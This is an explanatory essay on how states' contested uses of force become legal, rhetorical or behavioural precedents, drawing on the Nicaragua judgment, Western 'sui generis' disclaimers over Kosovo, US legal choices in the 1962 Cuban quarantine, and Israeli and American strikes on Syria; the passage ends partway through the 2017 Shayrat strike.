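# How rivals cite one state's contested use of force to justify their own

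## How a use of force becomes a precedent

In international law and politics, a precedent for the use of force is a military act that helps to change the law, or that other states later cite or imitate. Contested uses of force, meaning military acts whose legality a substantial number of states or lawyers dispute, cause the most trouble. If a government bombs a neighbour on doubtful legal grounds, a rival may cite that attack years later to defend a bombing of its own. Anyone considering a first strike, such as one on a nuclear plant or a rival's AI data centres, therefore has some reason to ask how others might use it as a precedent.

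### The rules and the missing judge

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, obliges every member to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence. The Charter allows two main exceptions. Under Article 42, the Security Council, a body of fifteen states, may authorise military action. Under Article 51, a state keeps its "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs", and must report its measures to the Council immediately. Much of the argument about particular wars concerns whether "if an armed attack occurs" covers a given case, such as an attack that has not yet begun or one by an armed group rather than a state.

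The ban on force also exists as customary international law, which is unwritten law formed by the general practice of states when they accept that practice as law. The International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts, drew up the standard guide to identifying such law, *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). A customary rule requires, first, practice that is widespread, representative and broadly consistent. Practice includes words, such as diplomatic protests, as well as actions. The second requirement is opinio juris, a state's belief that the law permits or requires what it does. For example, governments everywhere roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but this practice is not law because none of them thinks the law demands it. There is no "instant custom", so a single raid may start a change in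 the law but cannot complete it.

Courts seldom rule on whether one state's raid on another fell within an exception, as a judge eventually would in a domestic legal system. The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, can hear a dispute only if both sides have consented in some form. According to Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*, seventy-five states have accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, well under half the UN's membership, and their acceptance applies only towards one another. States can also limit that acceptance. Canada rewrote its declaration in 2023 to require six months' written notice before a state sues, which Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, regards as effectively a withdrawal.

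A state without such a declaration has to find a treaty that sends disputes to the Court and make its complaint fit that treaty. Ukraine tried this two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, suing under the Genocide Convention because Russia had accused it of genocide. According to the International Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *Allegations of Genocide* (2024), the judges agreed to consider whether there was credible evidence that Ukraine had committed genocide, but held by twelve votes to four that they could not decide whether Russia's use of force had violated the Convention. KHPG's *International Court of Justice rules that Russia must answer over Ukraine's Genocide case* quotes the judgment's explanation that the rules on force "are not governed by the Genocide Convention".

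The UN Security Council's substantive decisions need nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it decides on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto action against its own war. If a state ignores a judgment against it by the International Court of Justice, the winning state must turn to the same Council for enforcement. Most contested uses of force therefore never receive an authoritative ruling on their legality, and the reactions of other governments largely take the place of a verdict.

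### The Court's account of new exceptions

The leading account of how a use of force becomes a precedent comes from one of the few such cases to reach judgment. Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its waters and supporting the contras, rebels trying to overthrow its government. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice could not apply the UN Charter directly because an American reservation excluded disputes under multilateral treaties from its jurisdiction. The court had to rely on customary international law instead, so it had to explain how custom on the use of force survives and how it changes.

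The Court explained why states' repeated use of force does not undo the ban on it, even though custom is made from state practice. It held that conduct need only be generally consistent with a rule, provided that states treat departures as breaches and not as signs of a new rule. When a state appears to break the rule but pleads an exception contained within it, the Court said, the effect is to "confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the plea is valid. Even a state that wrongly claims self-defence accepts, by making the claim, that it needs such a justification for using force.

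A state may instead rely on "a novel right or an unprecedented exception". The Court held that this might tend to change custom "if shared in principle by other States". The acting state has to put the exception forward as law and other states have to share it, and even then custom may only move towards change. The Court was discussing the neighbouring rule against intervening in other states' affairs, by arms or otherwise, but it had set out its general approach for both rules together, and its reasoning also applies to the ban on force.

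The judges then looked for a claim of this kind and found none. American officials had said openly that they intervened in foreign countries because of those countries' domestic policies, ideology, level of armaments or direction of foreign policy. The Court classed these as statements of policy, not assertions of law. The United States' legal defence was collective self-defence, a classic ground. Nicaragua had expressed sympathy with rebels in El Salvador without claiming any legal right to intervene for them. The Court considered that it had no authority to attribute to states legal views "which they do not themselves advance".

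Courts give weight to what governments say about a use of force because the act by itself is ambiguous. An air raid looks the same whether the government that ordered it believes in a new right, is stretching an old one, or knows that it is breaking the law. Other states can hardly accept or reject a rule that nobody has proposed. The weakness of this method is that governments may be insincere, and the Court had only a modest check against that. If a state claims self-defence but never sent the Security Council the report that Article 51 requires, the omission may be evidence that it did not believe its own claim.

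*Norm Contestation in the Law Against War* (Lesch and Marxsen 2023) describes two kinds of doubt about the ban on the use of force. Thomas Franck argued in 1970 that the superpowers' interventions had eroded Article 2(4) "beyond recognition", and other writers have declared it dead after most large wars since. Ian Hurd argues that the ban is "law that cannot be broken", since each state judges for itself what threatens it and can describe nearly anything as lawful. Lesch and Marxsen reject both conclusions because violators usually claim to be complying with the rule, and criticism from other states can strengthen it. They also distinguish between disputes over how a rule applies to particular facts, attempts to change its content, and attacks on the international order as such.

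The distinction between applying a rule and changing it is useful, but not always clear. A government that wants more freedom to use force will usually interpret "armed attack" slightly more broadly than any has before and present this as ordinary self-defence, rather than claim a new exception. By the Court's reasoning, this confirms the ban, but if enough states accept the interpretation, it also widens the exception. Oxford University Press' *International law regarding use of force* compares the rules to a rubber band, which can take many shapes and return to its own unless someone pulls too hard. The comparison is fair for the ban as a whole, but exceptions that have been widened may not return to their earlier limits.

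### Three senses of precedent

When people warn that an attack "sets a precedent", they can mean other things besides a change in the law. An invented case helps to separate these meanings. Ardia bombs a half-built missile factory in Belland. Belland is not attacking or about to attack, so this is a preventive strike, meant to stop a danger that is not yet imminent. Ardia's foreign minister claims a legal right to destroy such factories before they can produce anything. A hundred states protest and none endorses the claim. Four years later, Corria bombs a factory in Dorland, and its ambassador reminds the Security Council of Ardia's strike. Historians later learn from the archives that Corria's cabinet had settled on its raid before Ardia's aircraft took off.

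Ardia's raid was a rhetorical precedent, an act that others cite to deflect blame, whether or not it changed the law. A legal precedent is an act that helps to change or clarify the law, together with the claims made for it and others' acceptance of it. The raid was not a legal precedent because others did not accept it. Nor was it a behavioural precedent, an act that makes another state more likely to use force, because Corria was going to bomb Dorland anyway.

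Corria's generals might instead have shelved their plan because they thought the consequences would be too severe, then revived it after seeing Ardia face only a month of bad press, without ever mentioning Ardia in public. In that case, the raid would be a behavioural precedent but neither of the other kinds. If most states had endorsed Ardia's claim but no government ever again wanted to bomb a factory, the law would have changed without anyone citing or imitating the raid.

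Rhetorical, legal and behavioural precedents require different evidence. A rhetorical precedent requires only a speech that cites the earlier act, and such speeches are easy to find. A legal precedent requires a survey of what many governments said and did. A behavioural precedent requires evidence of what the second state would have done if the first act had never happened, and governments rarely publish the documents that would settle this. The example of Corria's ambassador shows why a speech citing the earlier act can't settle it.

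Belland may be preparing to retaliate, a response open only to the victim of a strike. Licensing is the wider permission, legal or merely political, that the strike gives anyone to use force in the same way. In *Nicaragua* the International Court of Justice held that a state may exercise individual self-defence only if it has been the victim of an armed attack, and that its response must be necessary and proportionate. Other states may join in only if the victim declares that it has been attacked and asks for help. Armed reprisals, which use force to punish rather than defend, are unlawful even for the victim. Belland therefore needs no precedent to defend itself against Ardia. Corria, which nobody has attacked, has no right of self-defence against Dorland, so an earlier example makes up much of its justification.

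Retaliation and licensing also worry different governments. Ardia's fear of retaliation depends on how strong Belland is, while its fear of licensing depends on how exposed Ardia and its friends are to the same sort of strike from anyone. A great power that attacks a weak state may therefore have little to fear from its victim but much to fear from the example it sets, if it believes other states will follow it.

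### From the act to its effect

A use of force becomes a precedent in several steps. A state acts and either gives a reason or stays silent, other states react, a state later invokes the act (refers to it explicitly to defend a new one), and that invocation has an effect. The process can stop at any step.

It can break at the act, if the act stays secret. On the United Nations conclusions, conduct cannot contribute to custom until other states know of it. It can break at the reason. A government that pleads an established exception, and does not stretch it, has proposed nothing new; one that gives only political reasons has made no legal claim; one that gives no reason leaves others with no claim to accept. Then come the reactions. A new rule needs broad and representative acceptance with little or no objection, and a wave of protest turns the would-be precedent into one more breach. (Silence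 from other states can count as acceptance, though only where they knew of the act, were able to respond and had cause to.)

Later governments may never invoke the precedent, because no similar occasion arises or because they have a better argument. If one does invoke it, the cases may not match. The conclusions borrow a phrase from an older international judgment, the *Lotus* case, in which the court looked for "precedents offering a close analogy". A lawyer for the other side will concentrate on the differences. Finally, the invocation may have no effect, because other states remain unpersuaded, the public is indifferent, or the government would have gone to war anyway.

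Some kinds of precedent don't need the whole chain. In the second version of the story, Corria's generals only needed to see the raid and its consequences for Ardia. They needed no legal reason from Ardia and made no speech about it. Measures that work on the middle of the chain, such as careful legal wording or widespread protest, may therefore stop an act from changing the law while doing less to stop others from copying it. Protest discourages copying only to the extent that it worsens the consequences for the state that acted.

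### Why lawyers work from cases

Lawyers in this field study incidents because there are few judgments and the treaty text is only a few sentences long. Ruys, Corten and Hofer (2018) explain this practice and its dangers in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a large reference work on the use of force. By precedent they mean an episode of state practice together with the international reaction to it, not a court ruling. Relying on such episodes can keep the law consistent and make vague rules more definite, and states do it themselves in Security Council debates. The volume contains sixty-five case studies, all but one on incidents since the Charter, from the Korean War of 1950 to the West African intervention in the Gambia in 2017. The exception is the *Caroline* affair of 1837, which the editors felt unable to leave out because lawyers and governments cite it so often. Each chapter covers,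 in order, the facts and their political setting, the legal positions of the parties and the reactions of others, the legality of the operation, and any wider effect on the law.

The rigid plan is meant to correct bad habits in how past interventions are studied and cited. Ruys and colleagues observe that scholars and states have read the same incident in completely different ways, and have sometimes drawn from it a rule that the intervening state never claimed or that other governments rejected at the time. They also find that discussion relies heavily on interventions by a few Western states, especially the United States, which distorts the picture of what states in general do and accept.

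No template can remove the disagreement altogether. Respected lawyers disagreed over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. *Investigating Law, War and the Penumbra of Uncertainty*, the introduction to a book by an official who had worked in Britain's foreign ministry, describes two broad camps. "Restrictivists" accept only explicitly legal statements as opinio juris and want an overwhelming amount of practice before they will recognise new custom. "Expansionists" require less of both and admit more kinds of evidence. The two camps may therefore disagree about whether the same raid, with the same speeches and protests, is a precedent or a violation.

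A well-made case study is generally well suited to studying precedent in the legal and rhetorical senses, because it records claims and replies. It is much less useful for studying precedent's effect on behaviour. A collection of incidents includes only occasions when someone used force, so it leaves out any government that decided against force after considering the example it would set.

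## Declaring a case unique: the Kosovo disclaimers

A government that expects rivals to cite its use of force can issue a disclaimer, a statement that the case is unique (sui generis) or that nobody should treat it as a precedent. The best-known disclaimers concern Kosovo, a province of Serbia with an ethnic Albanian majority. Western governments issued them about both NATO's 1999 bombing campaign and their recognition of Kosovo as a state in 2008.

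### From the bombing to independence

Kosovo had wide autonomy within Serbia until Slobodan Milošević began to dismantle it in 1989. By 1998 the Kosovo Liberation Army, an Albanian guerrilla group, was attacking Serbian police, and the Yugoslav army was responding with operations against Albanian civilians. *The Kosovo Crisis*, by Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, recounts that the Security Council declared the situation a threat to peace in September 1998 and demanded a ceasefire, but never authorised force. Russia and China said at the time that they had let the Council's resolutions pass only because none of them authorised force, and no other member contradicted them.

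Yugoslav forces killed forty-five people in the village of Račak in January 1999, and peace talks failed soon afterwards. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, on 24 March. It stopped on 10 June, after Milošević had agreed to withdraw his forces from Kosovo. On the same day the Council adopted Resolution 1244, which placed the province under UN administration. Serbia kept its formal sovereignty, but according to Värk (2014), in *The Advisory Opinion on Kosovo's Declaration of Independence*, the arrangement made Kosovo effectively independent. Talks on its future made little progress, and on 17 February 2008 it declared independence. About a hundred states came to recognise it. (The International Court of Justice advised in 2010 that the declaration had not violated international law, without deciding whether Kosovo had a right to secede.)

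NATO's members never agreed on why the bombing was lawful. Only Belgium and Britain clearly claimed a right of humanitarian intervention (the use of force to stop atrocities in another country), though the Netherlands came close. Most of the others listed considerations, such as the suffering in Kosovo, the danger to its neighbours and Yugoslavia's defiance of the Security Council, without making clear what legal weight these carried.

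### What governments said

On 16 October 1998, when NATO had threatened force but had not yet begun bombing, the German foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, told parliament that the alliance had created no new legal basis for later interventions and that its decision "must not become a precedent". The French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, called the circumstances an exceptional combination ("conjonction exceptionnelle") and therefore no precedent.

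Germany and Belgium took a similar line at the UN General Assembly in September 1999. Belgium did not want other states to cite the Kosovo war as a precedent, yet that May its lawyers had defended the war at the International Court of Justice by citing earlier ones. They said there was "no shortage of precedents" for humanitarian intervention, among them India's war in East Pakistan, Tanzania's in Uganda and Vietnam's in Cambodia.

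Britain also spoke of an "exceptional measure", but it meant that states had a right to use force that they could seldom exercise, whereas Kinkel meant that nobody should do it again. Britain's ambassador told the Security Council that force was lawful because a humanitarian catastrophe was imminent, every other means had failed and the force proposed was the minimum necessary. Another case could meet those conditions, and in August 2013 the British government published the same doctrine as its legal position on chemical weapons in Syria.

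The disclaimers of 2008 were firmer. On the day Kosovo declared independence, the United States, Germany and the European members of the Security Council called its supervised independence sui generis in the *Joint Statement on Kosovo* (Croatian foreign ministry, 2008). Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, announced recognition the next day in *U.S. Recognizes Kosovo as Independent State* (Rice, 2008). She named three facts that in combination were "not found elsewhere": the break-up of Yugoslavia, the history of ethnic cleansing and crimes against civilians, and the long UN administration. She concluded that Kosovo "cannot be seen as a precedent" for any other current dispute.

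The European Union's foreign ministers adopted their own wording on 18 February, and Slovenia's ambassador sent it to the Security Council (Štiglic, *Letter dated 18 February 2008 from the Permanent Representative of Slovenia*, 2008). Citing the conflict of the 1990s and the period of UN administration, the ministers called Kosovo "a sui generis case" that left the principles of sovereignty and territorial integrity untouched. All twenty-seven governments accepted the text, according to DW's *Balkan Compromise* (2008), although Spain and several others refused to recognise Kosovo. The disclaimer probably made this agreement possible, since a government with separatists of its own could sign the text without promising them anything.

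The disclaimers of 1998 and 1999 concerned whether states may use force for humanitarian ends without the Council's authorisation, while those of 2008 concerned whether states may recognise a province that breaks away against its parent state's will. A rival that wanted to send troops into a neighbour's separatist region and then recognise the region as a state could cite both the use of force and the recognition.

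### Russia's warnings

Russia, Serbia's ally, had rejected the claim of uniqueness well before anyone recognised Kosovo. At a press conference on 31 January 2006, Vladimir Putin compared Kosovo to Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which had broken away from Georgia with Russian backing. If Kosovo were to have full independence, he asked, "why should we deny it to the Abkhaz and the South Ossetians?" He added, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (2006), that he was not talking about how Russia would act. But Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 1* records that Russian diplomats had already objected, in the last days of January, to a passage reaffirming Georgia's territorial integrity, which the Council had included in every substantive resolution on the conflict since 1994.

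Some Western officials saw merit in the comparison. In October 2006 Javier Solana, the EU's foreign policy chief, acknowledged that Kosovo's campaign could set a precedent for both Georgian regions, according to RFE/RL's *Kosovo* (2006). That month, though, Putin told EU leaders that Russia did not support the two regions' separation from Georgia, Caucasian Knot's *Putin* (2006) reported. He demanded "universal principles", which would either keep Kosovo in Serbia or open the way to independence for Russia's clients too.

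On 14 February 2008, three days before Kosovo declared independence, Putin said more bluntly that statements calling Kosovo unique were "all lies", according to Civil.ge's *Putin*. He argued that Kosovo, Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Transnistria (a breakaway part of Moldova) had all seen ethnic conflict, crimes by both sides and de facto independence. He also asked why Europeans did not recognise Northern Cyprus, which had run its own affairs for decades. A week later, after the first recognitions, Al Arabiya's *Kosovo independence terrible precedent* reported that he had called Kosovo a "terrible precedent" and compared it to a stick with two ends, saying the second would hit the West in the face.

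These warnings seemed to come true that August, when Russia fought Georgia and then recognised both regions, but Putin had been predicting a decision that his own government would make. The warnings would have sounded much the same whether he was sincerely objecting to double standards, making a threat to prevent recognition or preparing an excuse. They do show that Russia had its argument ready before the West acted, which is some reason to doubt that Western recognition gave it the idea. American officials evidently saw the risk. Civil.ge's *EU, U.S. Say Kosovo Unique Case* quotes their embassy in Georgia asking governments to avoid public statements that could harm a peaceful settlement over Abkhazia.

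### How a disclaimer is supposed to work

A disclaimer can work by denying opinio juris. A government that disowns any general right has not claimed the kind of new exception that, under *Nicaragua*, other states could come to share. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos read the French and German statements this way, and suggest that the two governments may even have been denying that they thought the bombing lawful.

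Kinkel's speech fits that interpretation badly. He said that the circumstances justified the use of force and that Germany shared this "legal opinion" with its partners. Calling an act lawful implies a rule that permits it and every other case that meets the rule's terms, but Kinkel wanted to justify the use of force without accepting such a rule.

A government can also declare a case unique by listing facts that set it apart. It accepts, at least by implication, that some rule allowed its act, but describes the circumstances so narrowly that no other case is likely to fit. Michael Matheson, a former legal adviser at the US State Department, has said that the United States did this deliberately over Kosovo in 1999. The Americans and many of their allies did not accept humanitarian intervention as a legal doctrine, so they relied on a combination of factors. This let NATO act without creating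 doctrines that might "later haunt the Alliance if misused by others".

A government can deny opinio juris by saying it did not believe the law permitted its action. If other states believe the denial, later crises do not weaken it, however similar they are, because it concerns the government's view of the law. A disclaimer that lists the facts of the case works only to the extent that those facts distinguish it from other crises.

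### Testing the list

The first item on Rice's list, the break-up of Yugoslavia, is unique mainly because it refers to one particular country. The Soviet Union broke up in the same years, and Abkhazia and South Ossetia had been autonomous units inside Soviet Georgia, much as Kosovo had been inside Serbia. If what matters is that a federation collapsed and left a discontented minority inside one of its republics, Kosovo's situation was common in the 1990s.

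Atrocities were common too, though it matters who suffered them. Separatists in Abkhazia drove out most of the region's ethnic Georgians during the war of 1992–93. If ethnic cleansing supports a claim to independence because nobody should have to live under a government that tried to expel them, it supports the Kosovo Albanians' claim far more than the Abkhaz leadership's.

The UN administration is the best item on the list. The UN had governed Kosovo for almost nine years, and it had never governed Abkhazia, South Ossetia, Transnistria or Northern Cyprus. However, this was a consequence of NATO's own war. If a state can bomb a country, help to bring about an unusual regime in part of it and then cite the regime as proof that the case is unique, the condition is a weak safeguard against imitation. (Only the Security Council could supply a UN administration, which is some protection.)

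These three facts do not lead to independence, even together. All three also applied to Eastern Slavonia, a part of Croatia that Serb forces seized as Yugoslavia fell apart, driving out most of its Croats. The UN later administered it, though only for two years, and it returned to Croatia in 1998. The facts may distinguish Kosovo from other places, but they do not explain why Kosovo should be a state.

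Ker-Lindsay (2013), in *Preventing the emergence of self-determination as a norm of secession*, makes a broader case against the "unique case" argument. Kosovo's supporters justified its independence by special circumstances, such as human rights abuses, and insisted that it was not an exercise of self-determination, the right of a people to choose its political status. Ker-Lindsay finds that these justifications, singly or together, have serious consequences for separatist conflicts elsewhere. A government that hopes to avoid a general right of secession can therefore give separatists arguments to copy.

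The German lawyer Stefan Oeter (2015) reaches a similar view from the law of recognition in *The Kosovo Case*. Traditionally, recognising a breakaway region while its parent state is still resisting is an unlawful intervention without some special justification. Oeter accepts that only special circumstances can explain why so many states recognised Kosovo, but denies that they made it as unique as Washington and most EU governments claimed. Those circumstances may explain the politics of recognition without providing the legal justification it needed.

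Putin's list was no more neutral than Rice's. Ethnic conflict, crimes on both sides and de facto independence describe a great many places because they leave out so much. Edward Lucas of *The Economist* pointed out one omission to RFE/RL in 2006: Kosovo was not the client of a powerful neighbouring state, as Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Transnistria were. Any common standard would have to forbid such sponsorship, which would create difficulties for Russia. Lucas also raised Chechnya, which Russia had fought two wars to keep. Nearly everything in Putin's and Rice's descriptions is true, although they support opposite conclusions about whether Kosovo is unique.

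### Whether later users are bound

No rule requires a later government to accept an earlier one's account of why a case was special. Precedents do not formally bind states either, but the Wilson Center's *Is Kosovo a Precedent?* notes that international lawyers try in practice to keep the rules consistent across similar cases. They will compare the facts themselves, whatever the acting state declared.

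Vaughan Lowe, a British international lawyer, warned in evidence to a parliamentary committee in 2000 that if NATO called its campaign sui generis and not a precedent, other states would treat that claim as a precedent for using force whenever they said their own circumstances were sui generis. Lowe thought it might be more prudent to write down a new rule, since a rule at least has conditions that others can check.

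The best argument for disclaimers is that they can help third states decide whether to accept a comparison. When Russia cited Kosovo in 2014 to defend its annexation of Crimea, *Kosovo, South Ossetia, and Crimea*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, responded partly with the usual reasons for treating Kosovo as unique. Unlike Crimea, Kosovo had spent close to a decade under international administration, UN resolutions had left its final status open, and it had seen serious ethnic violence. Värk also finds the two cases only superficially comparable.

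Critics could have pointed to these differences even if Rice and the EU had said nothing in 2008, but the earlier list shows that governments did not invent them six years later to suit a quarrel with Russia. It also lets a state that recognised Kosovo refuse to recognise Abkhazia without contradicting itself, which helps governments already inclined to refuse. It can do little to restrain a rival that has troops on the ground and is willing to rely on a weak justification.

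Even without the disclaimers of 1998 and 1999, opposition from other states would probably have kept a right of humanitarian intervention from emerging in the law on force. Russia, China, India and the Rio Group of Latin American states condemned the bombing, and in September 1999 the Group of 77, then made up of 132 mostly developing countries, rejected any such right. The Security Council voted down a Russian draft condemning NATO by twelve to three, but that did not amount to approving the bombing, and several members thought the draft unfair because it ignored Yugoslavia's own violations. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos conclude that Kosovo is a precedent against a right of humanitarian intervention because so many states rejected it.

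### Admitting the breach

Some lawyers would prefer governments to stop claiming legality and admit that they are breaking the law for compelling reasons. The German lawyer Bruno Simma, later a judge at the International Court of Justice, wrote in 1999 that "only a thin red line" separated NATO's action from legality. He argued that NATO had stayed as close as it could to the Security Council's resolutions and lacked only the authorisation. Simma would tolerate illegality as an explicit last resort where the reasons were as convincing as in Kosovo, but thought that making the exception a general policy would undermine collective security.

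Thomas Franck, who in 1970 had declared the ban on force eroded, later compared such cases to mitigation in a criminal court. A judge may convict a defendant but impose only a nominal penalty because of the circumstances, without changing the law against the offence. Similarly, other states could treat an intervention as a breach but attach few consequences to it. This fits the Court's reasoning in *Nicaragua* on how the ban survives violations.

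Michael Byers and Simon Chesterman, who also discuss this option, consider it "extremely unlikely" that workable criteria for unauthorised humanitarian intervention will ever satisfy more than a handful of states. If they are right, Lowe's written rule is not available, and admitting a breach looks better. But someone has to accept the mitigation too, and there is seldom an international judge to do so. Governments would decide for themselves whether an illegal war was "legitimate", a word that Franchini and Tzanakopoulos consider too vague to settle anything. Chesterman also warned that exceptional responses can quickly become rules.

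No NATO government admitted that the Kosovo intervention was illegal. Italy's foreign minister, Lamberto Dini, came nearest when he told parliament in April 1999 that the allies had no agreed legal basis for such missions. Nine days later Yugoslavia sued ten of them, including Italy, and an admission of illegality would have been difficult to explain in court. But for a state worried about imitators, admitting illegality has one advantage over claiming uniqueness, because a rival that wants to copy the admission has to concede that its own action is illegal too.

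## Giving no legal reason for using force

Other states can still learn something from a disclaimer about why a government thought it could use force, so some governments try to reveal less of their legal reasoning. After striking a Syrian airbase in 2017, the United States admitted the attack but offered no basis for it in international law. When its navy cut off arms shipments to Cuba in 1962, it relied on one legal basis and avoided another. Israel refused for more than ten years to admit that it had bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007.

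A state practises strategic silence when it withholds a legal reason for using force, or does not admit to using it, in order to limit the example the act sets. Governments also keep quiet because their lawyers have no good argument or because boasting might provoke the victim, so silence alone does not prove that a state was trying to avoid setting an example. The acting state's silence tends to prevent the act from changing the law, but lawyers sometimes treat other states' silence as consent, which helps the act change the law.

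### The Cuban quarantine

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced on 22 October that the US Navy would stop ships carrying "offensive" weapons to the island. His officials called the measure a "quarantine" because a blockade traditionally implied a state of war. It lasted until 20 November, and the navy detained and inspected only one ship. The quarantine was still a use of force against Soviet and neutral shipping, and it needed a justification under the UN Charter.

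Washington found a legal reason in the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body for the Americas. Under the Rio Treaty, a 1947 defence pact, its members could recommend armed measures by a two-thirds vote against any situation that might endanger the peace of the continent, and on 23 October they did. But Article 53 of the UN Charter forbids regional bodies to take "enforcement action" without authorisation from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's deputy legal adviser, argued that "enforcement" meant compulsory measures, whereas the OAS had only made a recommendation. His superior, Abram Chayes, later conceded that this was a "drastically" narrow reading of the article, according to Bauer (2018), in *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis*.

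The legal case did not mention self-defence, although the government had a self-defence argument ready. In an opinion for the Justice Department (1962), dated 30 August, Norbert Schlei had argued that the United States could use force to remove Soviet missile bases from Cuba. He accepted that a missile base would ordinarily justify force only if an attack from it was imminent. But he thought that the Monroe Doctrine, an American warning of 1823 to European powers to stay out of the hemisphere, had created a special law of self-defence for the Americas, with looser conditions.

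Schlei also thought Moscow could not use the same argument against American missile bases abroad, because none of the host countries was subject to a comparable doctrine or lay within the acknowledged limits of the Soviet security system. But he doubted that Washington would have protested seriously if the Soviet Union had used force in Hungary solely to keep out Western missiles. His argument defended the bases in Turkey but conceded Moscow a similar right in eastern Europe.

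### Why the lawyers left out self-defence

Chayes wrote in a 1974 book that a plea of self-defence would have been a "signal" that the United States did not take the law very seriously. Colman (2019), in *Towards ‘world support’ and ‘the ultimate judgment of history’*, adds that Chayes thought such a plea would have left the matter to "national discretion". If a threatening deployment counts as an armed attack, each government can decide for itself when it may use force. Any state could use the same rule, so this is a worry about precedent in a broad sense, but Chayes presented it mainly as a matter of respect for law.

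Chayes was more specific in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, an American television history. If the missiles in Cuba were an armed attack, he asked, "what about our missiles in Turkey or Italy"? By that definition the United States had already attacked the Soviet Union, and Moscow could have claimed self-defence against the bases. He mentioned this as one of the problems with arguing self-defence, then moved on to the OAS. He did not say that fear of Soviet imitation had decided the choice.

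Papers from the week of the decision suggest a simpler explanation, that the lawyers thought self-defence was the weaker argument. The Justice Department's *Legal and Practical Consequences of a Blockade of Cuba* (1962), an unsigned memorandum of 19 October, calls self-defence "a difficult argument" because the Charter requires an armed attack. It calls acting in an emergency on behalf of a regional organisation "an easier argument".

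Kennedy's advisers debated the law that same day, and Meeker's notes of the discussion are in Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general, and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought self-defence was enough justification. Meeker disagreed because nobody had made an armed attack on any country. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, wanted a strong legal case because the Soviets considered legality important. The notes don't record anyone asking how Moscow might reuse the American argument, though a summary by one participant could easily have left that out.

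Some officials admitted privately that the missiles in Turkey were comparable. L. W. Fuller, a State Department planner, called the claim that Soviet missiles were offensive and American ones defensive "a plain, subjective rationalisation". Richard Pedersen, at the US mission to the United Nations, wrote that in international law the missiles in Cuba and Turkey were "equally legal". According to Colman's references, these remarks date from 29 October and 4 December, after Washington had chosen its legal case. They show that officials recognised the weakness, but they don't show that it had guided the lawyers.

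The clearest fear of setting a precedent concerned the argument Washington did use. In November 1962 Chayes wanted to publish the legal case in *Foreign Affairs*. Harlan Cleveland, who ran the State Department's office for international organisations, objected that Moscow could use the same doctrine to justify sending the Warsaw Pact, its military alliance, against an eastern European country "striving for freedom". The secretary of state backed Chayes, and the article appeared. When the Soviet Union and four allies invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, Moscow chiefly cited an alleged invitation and collective self-defence, not the OAS argument.

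Allies worried too, including Australia, which wanted to keep the right to host American weapons. Colman found that Australian officials feared a future Soviet blockade of their country "in the name of a 'quarantine'" if they agreed that missiles in Cuba were an act of aggression. Leaving out the words "self-defence" did not remove the danger for Australia, because the Soviet Union could still copy the blockade and the description of the missiles as aggression.

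Meeker later tried to limit the legal case with his own disclaimer. In a 1963 article that Bauer quotes, he said that the government had put forward no "new doctrines of wide application" and had considered a single situation on its facts. But Colman reports that Meeker also told the American ambassador to the United Nations that they had "made some unexpected new law".

The government did not keep self-defence out of the discussion either. Kennedy had warned in September that the United States would do "whatever must be done" to protect its security, and he used similar language when he announced the quarantine. A government can choose its own legal argument but has little control over what others later say its act stood for. Academic lawyers turned Kennedy's language into a legal argument for self-defence, among them Myres McDougal of Yale in *The Soviet-Cuban Quarantine and Self-Defense*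 (1963). Chayes told WGBH that most people thought the quarantine was legal but preferred to defend it as self-defence.

### Two strikes on Syria

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007. Syria announced the same day that Israeli aircraft had violated its airspace and dropped munitions, but did not mention a reactor. Israel's government refused to comment, and its military censor restricted Israeli media. On 2 October the censor let them confirm an attack on a military target, without identifying it.

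American officials supplied much of the missing explanation on 24 April 2008, when they published intelligence that the building had been an almost finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. They described it as a threat to peace in the region. Syria denied that it was a reactor, but in 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, concluded that it very likely was. Israel formally admitted the raid only on 21 March 2018. Its ministers said that Israel would not let its enemies acquire nuclear weapons, and some presented the raid as a warning to Iran. Under the approach in *Nicaragua*, these were statements of policy, not claims of a legal right.

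The best evidence suggests that Israel kept quiet to avoid retaliation, rather than to avoid setting a legal example for other states. In his memoirs, George W. Bush recalled that Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, wanted secrecy so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would not feel forced to strike back. Israel's silence let Assad play down the raid, and he had his own reasons not to draw attention to a secret reactor. The silence may also have limited the raid's use as a legal example, but that looks like a side effect. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, it claimed self-defence, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The Council did nothing about the 2007 raid on Syria. Israel's silence may not explain the difference, however, since Iraq had pressed its complaint and Syria had something to hide.

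On 4 April 2017, a chemical attack killed more than eighty people in the rebel-held Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Early on 7 April, Syrian time, American warships fired fifty-nine cruise missiles at Shayrat, the airbase from which Washington said the attack had come. Donald Trump announced the strike within hours. He spoke of a "vital national security interest" in deterring the use of chemical weapons, and said that Syria had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention and ignored the Security Council. Later that day Nikki Haley, his ambassador to the United Nations, told the Council that the strike was a measured step and that the United States was prepared to do more. In his letter to Congress of 8 April, Trump relied on his powers under the American constitution.

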